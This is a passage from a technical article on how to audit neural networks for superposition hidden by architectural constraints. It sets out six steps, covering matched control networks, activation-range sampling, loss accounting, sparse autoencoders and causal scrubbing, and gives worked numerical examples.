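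This conclusion is fairly secure for the nodes in the published circuits but much less secure for everything outside them. No one has compared how much features overlap in the residual streams of a sparse and a dense model with equal loss. The greater reliance on exact activation strengths is the only measured change that might indicate displacement, and it would do so only if those strengths carried unrelated features.

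The same team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. With such a pair, researchers could look for the same feature in both networks and measure how much it overlaps with other features in each.

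## How to audit a network for hidden superposition

No one seems to have published a complete procedure for finding superposition that a network's design has hidden. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describes a field in which most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundations. The procedure below combines separate methods, most of which researchers developed for other purposes:

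1. List the parts that the constraint doesn't reach, and the rescalings that leave the output unchanged.
2. Train a matched network without the constraint.
3. Examine units over their full range of activation, before and after each normalization.
4. Keep only the interpreted part of the activations and measure the loss.
5. Fit sparse autoencoders of equal size at every site in both networks.
6. Test the claimed circuits by intervening on them.

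The list and the matched network come first because the later measurements are hard to interpret without them. The study of the "left" and "right" neuron, for instance, found more mixing after the normalization than before, but included no ordinary network for comparison.

### Step 1: list the unconstrained parts and the free rescalings

The auditor goes through every vector the network computes and lists those the constraint does not act on directly. In a softmax linear unit network, these include the activations after the extra LayerNorm. In a weight-sparse transformer, they include the running sum in the residual stream. In a concept bottleneck, they include the exact values of the concept scores, to which leakage measures apply.

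The rescalings need a list of their own, because a designer can mistake a change of scale for a change of meaning. Three are common in transformers:

- Divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by c, and multiply its outgoing weights by c.
- Multiply a head's queries by c and divide its keys by c. Their dot product, and so the attention pattern, stays the same.
- Multiply the whole vector that enters a normalization by a positive number, which can differ from token to token.

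LayerNorm also subtracts a mean and applies learned gains and offsets. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out that the neighbouring weights can absorb all three. Only the division by the standard deviation has to stay as a separate, nonlinear step, so that is the part to audit.

The auditor can then apply each rescaling with c = 10, check that the outputs haven't changed, and recompute every interpretability score. A score that changes partly measures scale. Total activity in a ReLU layer falls tenfold under this test, while the score Jermyn and colleagues used for their toy neurons stays the same.

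Elhage and colleagues did this kind of analysis for softmax linear units when they noticed that training with x · exp(x) would give an identical model. Such a list shows where to look and which scores to distrust, but it doesn't measure superposition. It can also be incomplete. For example, a codebook network apparently stored information about fighting at the neighboring word, a place few people would have thought to list.

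### Step 2: train a matched network

The control should use the same data, data order, random seed and training length as the constrained network. It often can't match that network in both size and loss, because many constraints raise the loss at a given size.

An audit should include two controls, one with the same width as the constrained network and one with the same loss. The control with equal loss is often narrower, and a narrower residual stream forces features to overlap more, so the constrained network's extra width may fully explain why it has less overlap. Gao and colleagues matched their main comparison on loss, while Korznikov and colleagues trained both kinds of control. Each network also needs runs with several random seeds to show whether a difference in overlap is larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

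When a designer adds the constraint to a finished model by training it further, the control needs the same extra training. The work by Baroni and colleagues illustrates why. They removed every LayerNorm from OpenAI's GPT-2 models during a short period of fine-tuning, and fine-tuned a second copy of each model for just as long without removing anything. These are the losses on held-out web text:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
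|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing the normalization raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.07 compared with the fine-tuned copies. It seems to lower the loss at every size when compared with the original models, but that improvement came from the extra training.

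### Ordinary neurons are better than their reputation

The control's circuits may also need fewer neurons than an auditor expects. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, as in "the athlete that the managers like", in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with no constraint on its neurons. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the rest to their mean activations, and tested the result on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is close to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed.

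Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those studies measured the MLP layer at its output, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons' activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better ranking method closed the remaining gap. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation that is exact for the given input, then estimates every neuron's effect in a single backward pass.

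So an auditor who measured the constrained network at its neurons and the control at its MLP outputs could credit the constraint with a hundredfold improvement that came entirely from the choice of site. Gao and colleagues avoided this mistake by using activations after the nonlinearity in both networks, but their sixteenfold difference would be more convincing if someone also used the newer ranking method to find circuits in the dense model. In their tests, ranking by attribution did much worse than learned pruning, though they used an older form of attribution.

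The result doesn't show that ordinary neurons have single meanings. Two hundred neurons can control verb agreement while each also responds to several other things. The autoencoders in the comparison took the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream as input, not the neuron activations themselves. When Arora and colleagues traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The roles of the other 234 are much less clear. Still, showing that a task needs only a few neurons is no longer evidence for a special architecture unless the ordinary network needs clearly more.

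### Step 3: look at the whole range of activation

People usually interpret a neuron by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, but this can be misleading. In an invented example, a neuron fires at about 6 on 1,000 tokens of legal text and at about 0.75 on 100,000 tokens of miscellaneous text. The top 20 examples are all legal, so the neuron seems to have a single meaning. But the miscellaneous text accounts for 75,000 of its 81,000 units of total activation, or 93%.

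Total activation exaggerates the importance of weak responses. For small changes, a neuron's effect on the predictions grows roughly with the square of its activation, as in the formula for the effectiveness of virtual weights. On that measure, legal text contributes 1,000 × 36 = 36,000 and the rest contributes about 56,000, so the label "legal text" would still leave out about 61% of the neuron's effect.

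A better method is to divide the range of activation, including negative values, into bands and draw the same number of examples from each. Raters then judge whether each example fits the neuron's description, without knowing which band or network it came from or whether the activation was measured before or after a normalization. Gao and colleagues partly did this. They discarded nodes that did nothing, picked from the rest at random, and looked at texts from the top and bottom 5% of each node's activations. Many of the nodes seemed somewhat interpretable, but a mixed feature would most easily escape notice in the middle 90%, which they left out.

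This reveals unrelated weak responses that don't appear among the top examples. It doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses them, and it does little to detect information carried by the exact strength of a response to a single kind of text. To check for that information, the auditor can repeat the test in which Gao and colleagues restricted each node to two values. They tried cutting points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along each node's range, set the two values to the average activation on either side, and then trained the values further. If the network still performs the task with a node restricted this way, the exact strength of that node's response doesn't carry a second attribute that matters for the task.

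### Replacing the division with a constant

If an auditor suspects that a normalization restores mixed features, the direct test is to take away its division by the standard deviation, σ. Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with its average over many tokens, so every token gets the same scaling and the step becomes linear. (Heimersheim had presented an earlier version of this work in 2024 under the title *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.)

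Replacing every normalization at once breaks the model, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each. They started with the normalizations before the MLP layers, whose replacement caused the largest jumps in loss. They also added a loss term that encourages σ to be similar at every position.

GPT-2's average loss suggests that it needs the token-by-token scaling very little. But on The Pile, a broader collection of text, GPT-2 XL without this scaling had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, while the median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. A handful of strange sequences caused the difference in averages. An auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the model was broken, but filtering out those sequences beforehand would hide the problem.

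These normalizations are on the residual stream. Nobody seems to have tried replacing σ with a constant in the extra LayerNorm that follows a softmax linear unit, which would give direct evidence on whether mixed features pass through in small activations, as suspected. With a constant σ, the softmax denominator would no longer cancel, so the change would degrade the clean features as well as the mixed ones. Starting from the equivalent form x · exp(x) would avoid this, but strong activations would become enormous and fine-tuning might be difficult.

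Fine-tuning a network to work without its normalization can also change how it works internally. If small activations carried mixed features, fine-tuning might move those features to the attention heads instead of removing them. The auditor would have to repeat the other steps on the altered network.

Removing LayerNorm also lets researchers check shortcuts in their analysis. They often estimate an attention head's direct contribution to the next token's score by holding σ fixed, even though removing the head would change σ. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that this estimate's error averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error is necessarily zero. A related shortcut, attribution patching, did not become significantly more accurate, so normalization was evidently not its main source of error.

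### Step 4: keep only what has an explanation

The fourth step measures how much of a layer's work the interpretations cover. For each neuron, the auditor keeps the activation wherever the text fits the neuron's description and replaces it with the neuron's mean everywhere else. Then the auditor runs the network and compares three losses. The numbers here are invented:

| Run | Loss |
|---|---|
| Layer intact | 3.00 |
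| Whole layer ablated | 3.60 |
| Only the interpreted part kept | 3.30 |

The layer lowers the loss by 0.60. The interpreted part alone lowers it by 0.30. So the share explained is

(3.60 − 3.30) / (3.60 − 3.00) = 0.5

and half of the layer's contribution has no explanation yet. That half isn't necessarily superposition. It could be a clean feature that the descriptions missed, or noise that the descriptions rightly ignore but the later layers depend on.

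The reverse test, which keeps only the uninterpreted part, is also worth running. If the loss is then 3.20, the uninterpreted part explains 67%, and the two shares add up to 117%. Each part can evidently do some of what the other does. A network like this could pass a test of its labelled neurons while the uninterpreted part carries a second, unlabelled copy of the same information.

The share explained depends heavily on how the auditor ablates the layer. If a harsher method gives a loss of 4.20 for the ablated layer and the other two losses stay the same, the share rises from 50% to 75%, although the network and the interpretations haven't changed. The auditor should therefore use the same ablation for both networks and report the three losses as well as the ratio.

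Rare features are a worse problem. A feature that appears on one token in a million and lowers the loss on that token by 5 lowers the average loss by only 0.000005. A thousand such features together lower it by 0.005, which is less than 1% of the layer's 0.60 reduction. The interpretations could therefore explain 99% of that reduction and still miss a thousand features, and in theory rare features are the ones that should be in superposition. The only remedy is to repeat the accounting on text selected to contain these features, which requires some idea of what they are.

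Researchers have used this kind of accounting on much smaller parts of a network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied it to single weights. Gao and colleagues used it to check their claim that one query in the string-closing circuit is constant. Zeroing the head's output raised the loss on ordinary training text by 0.000147 per token, and fixing the query at a constant value raised it by 0.000026. Treating the query as constant therefore preserves about 82% of the head's effect on the loss. For whole layers, one of Bricken and colleagues' three criteria for a good decomposition is that the features explain a significant part of what the layer does, as measured by the loss.

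Autoencoders never rebuild an activation vector perfectly, and the difference is an error vector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which looks for circuits in the model Gemma-2-2B, computes this error on the original input and adds it back unchanged, so that the model with autoencoders inserted gives the same outputs as before. This is sensible for ranking features, but it would make loss accounting meaningless, because the loss would stay at the original 3.00 and the share explained would be 100% for any autoencoder, however bad. The auditor has to leave the error out or list it as unexplained.

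### Step 5: fit equal autoencoders in both networks

Displacement means that features overlap somewhere else in the network, so the auditor has to compare the unconstrained parts of the two networks. Sparse autoencoders are the obvious tool. The auditor should train them on sites that include the neuron activations, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs, the residual stream after every layer, and the activations before and after any normalization step that looked suspicious earlier. Each pair of autoencoders should have the same dictionary size, amount of training data and limit on active features.

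Equal size matters because a larger dictionary offers more candidates for a neat explanation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the autoencoders have 425,984 features for the residual stream, while the model has 239,616 MLP neurons. A smaller circuit from the larger pool isn't necessarily evidence that its units are better.

One useful measure is how many features must be active at once to recover a fixed share of the loss, say 90%. A site with heavily mixed activity should need more. With invented numbers, the comparison could come out in two ways:

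| Site | Control | Constrained: mixing reduced | Constrained: mixing displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Attention outputs | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Residual stream | 40 | 38 | 60 |

Someone who measured only the neurons would see the same success whether the network had removed superposition or moved it elsewhere. Counting the active features in each part of the network measures superposition only indirectly. A part could need more active features because it does more work, and those features might be perpendicular. So the auditor also needs to measure the angles between the dictionary directions.

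Those angles need careful interpretation, because 16,000 directions in a 2,000-dimensional stream have to overlap, whatever the network does. By the Welch bound, the typical overlap is at least 0.02. That minimum comes from the size of the dictionary, so only overlap above it can reflect the network. It helps to leave out dictionary features that never fire and to give more weight to pairs that are sometimes active together, since only those pairs can interfere.

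A more powerful decoder can make the audit less accurate. It might extract features that the network itself can't, and the audit would then count superposition that plays no part in the computation. Bricken and colleagues chose autoencoders partly for this reason. An autoencoder's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the network is.

No published study seems to have fitted equal autoencoders throughout a constrained network and its control. Arora and colleagues compared three sites in Llama and reported further results for two Gemma 2 models, but none of these models was constrained. They also list known faults of the method, including that a growing dictionary tends to split one feature into several narrow ones, and that a narrow feature can absorb cases that belong to a broader one. A constraint might change how often this happens,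 which would look like a change in superposition.

A second check on the residual stream doesn't depend on an autoencoder for the stream itself. The auditor can use the helpfulness score from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* to compare how many virtual weights are harmful in each network. Single weights can be misleading, as the same study shows. In one feature that fires on line breaks, the largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These weights don't show that the feature tracks position, because attention brings in position information of the opposite sign, and the two add up to roughly a constant.

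### Autoencoders on untrained networks

A common objection to this step is that sparse autoencoders find plausible features even in networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the features probably don't reflect what the networks compute.

A random layer still produces different activations for "bank" and "river", because their embeddings differ and a random matrix rarely maps different vectors to the same one. An autoencoder can pick up that difference and produce a feature that fires on "bank". A rater would correctly call the feature clean, but its structure comes from the text.

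The objection is serious for audits that count interpretable features, but much less so for audits that measure loss. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has a loss of about ln 4,096, or 8.3, and ablating a layer hardly changes it. An autoencoder can find interpretable features in such a layer, but they can't recover a reduction in loss that the layer never produced.

The auditor should therefore fit the same autoencoders to untrained copies of both networks and discard any measure that gives similar results before and after training. Comparing the constrained network with its control also helps to rule out features that come from the text, since these should appear in both. This works only if the autoencoder produces spurious features at the same rate in each network. The rates could well differ, because activations that are mostly zero are easier for an autoencoder to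 reconstruct.

### Step 6: test the claimed circuits causally

The last step asks whether the parts with clear meanings really produce the behaviour. Arora and colleagues use two standard measures. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, measured as a difference in scores. Then

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(everything) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(everything) − m(nothing)]

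where "nothing" means that every node is at its mean. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network should achieve nothing without it. If the full model prefers the right answer by 4 points, the ablated model by 0, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the remainder by 1.2 (invented numbers), the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness 0.3. The circuit looks nearly sufficient, but something outside it can do almost a third of the job. That is where an auditor would look for a hidden copy.

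Circuits can also contain parts that contribute little. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to published circuits and reports that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. Drori's nonsense task is a useful additional check, because a search that finds a small circuit for something the network never learned can't be trusted on the real task.

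Choosing a replacement for a removed activation is difficult. Some researchers swap activations between two similar prompts that have different answers, but Gao and colleagues warn that this misses anything the two prompts have in common. In one of their tasks, the network must track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name.

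### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* sets a stricter standard. It tests an explanation by replacing activations in every way the explanation allows. Suppose the explanation is that a neuron detects whether a token is inside quotation marks, and that nothing else about the neuron matters. For each test text, the method replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a random other text where the token is likewise inside or outside quotation marks. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their activations from any random text. The method works backwards from the output through the whole network and makes all these replacements together. If the explanation is right, the loss stays the same.

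This is a good way to catch a second meaning. If the quotation neuron also responds to base64, and later layers use that response, the replacements scramble the base64 information and the loss rises. Setting other neurons to their means would not remove the second meaning, because the quotation neuron's activation would still carry both.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Each explanation of the model was scored on a scale where 100% meant the model's normal loss and 0% meant its loss with randomly shuffled labels. A general explanation of which attention heads matter, plus details about how two of them work, scored 88%. Adding details about a third head lowered the score to 72%, because each extra claim permits more replacements. In a two-layer language model, the standard explanation of how heads continue a repeated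 sequence scored only 35%. A revised explanation, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and use several other routes, scored 86%.

Low scores like these are common. Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully pass the test. They report that in early experiments even its weaker half, which replaces supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random text, was much harder to satisfy than replacing those nodes with their means. They defend using means by arguing that moving a network away from its normal activations should usually hurt its performance and so make a circuit look worse, but Drori's results suggest that it can also make a circuit look better.

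One weakness of causal scrubbing that matters particularly for superposition is that the test itself can reduce interference. Suppose two unwanted contributions are each +1 or −1 and always have the same sign. Their sum is +2 or −2, and its average square is 4. If scrubbing draws them from different texts, they have the same sign only half the time, and the average square falls to 2. The explanation being tested then appears to work better than it should, because scrubbing has reduced interference that harms the real network.

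An explanation that describes interference as noise can also pass scrubbing, even if a neuron mixes two features. Scrubbing replaces the interference between them with similar interference from other texts, so the loss hardly changes. The test checks whether the explanation is correct, not whether each neuron represents a single feature. Scrubbing also can't distinguish a detector for one feature from a detector for another if the two always occur together in the data, so the auditor needs text in which one appears without the other.

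Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever the addition would change the result most, which would expose correlations that the original explanation left out. But the scores remain hard to interpret, and one of the method's developers later wrote of being "pretty confused" about what they mean. A score of 72%, for example, could mean that the explanation is mostly right or that it misses something essential. For an audit, the safest use of the scores is to compare the constrained network with its control, using explanations of similar detail.

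### Practising on networks with known circuits

An audit that finds no hidden superposition is reassuring only if it would have detected any that was there. One way to check this is to run the audit on networks whose inner workings are already known.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* explains that ordinary causal tests require researchers to guess what structure to test for, so they may miss the real one. Interchange intervention training avoids the guesswork by building the structure into the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) supplies the theory, in which a simple algorithm explains a network if it faithfully simplifies the network's detailed workings.

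Suppose a network has to add three numbers, and we assign one of its nodes the sum of the first two. We run the network on 2, 3 and 4, but replace that node's activation with the one it has when the input is 6, 1 and 5. The node now represents 6 + 1 = 7, so the network should answer 7 + 4 = 11. Training rewards the network for giving the right answer on normal inputs and 11 after the swap.

However, this leaves the other nodes unchecked. When Gupta and colleagues examined networks trained this way in 2024, they found that nodes with no assigned role could still take part in the computation. A penalty on MLP neurons leaves the same gap. Their stricter version adds a third term to the loss:

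total loss = a · (normal error) + b · (error after swapping an assigned node) + c · (error after swapping an unassigned node)

For the last term, the right answer is the original one, since an unassigned node shouldn't affect the answer. In the example, swapping any unassigned node should leave the answer at 9.

Even this version may have a loophole. If training swaps only one unassigned node at a time, two of them could carry the same information, so that one still supplies it when the other is swapped. A later variant therefore swaps a random subset of the unassigned nodes at every step, half of them on average.

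The two kinds of network are well suited to testing an audit, which should find the hidden computation in networks from the looser training and little or none in those from the stricter training. However, the networks are small, and most perform simple tasks such as checking brackets. The test is also for computation in unexpected places, which needn't involve superposition. Researchers have begun to run several known circuits through the same MLP layer to try to produce mixed neurons, but nobody seems to have confirmed that such neurons form.

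### When the measure becomes the target

Any of these measures becomes much less informative once a designer trains a network to score well on it. Networks from the strict version of interchange training pass the swapping test because training rewarded them for passing it. If a designer penalized overlap as measured by a particular autoencoder, the network could learn activations that score well on that measure but still overlap. Elhage and colleagues similarly now trust top examples least in networks built to make strong activations look clean.

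Selecting a network by its interpretability score has the same effect as training on that score, but weaker. A team that trains 50 networks and publishes the one with the best score has optimised for the score, even if the loss never included it.

One of the developers of causal scrubbing suggests using its score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations another way, such as by whether they help construct inputs that fool the network. The same division would suit an audit. The designers can train against one measure, while the auditor keeps others back and fits new autoencoders, with new random seeds, after training. Predictions about new inputs are especially hard to game. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes that no term in the network's training objective had rewarded.
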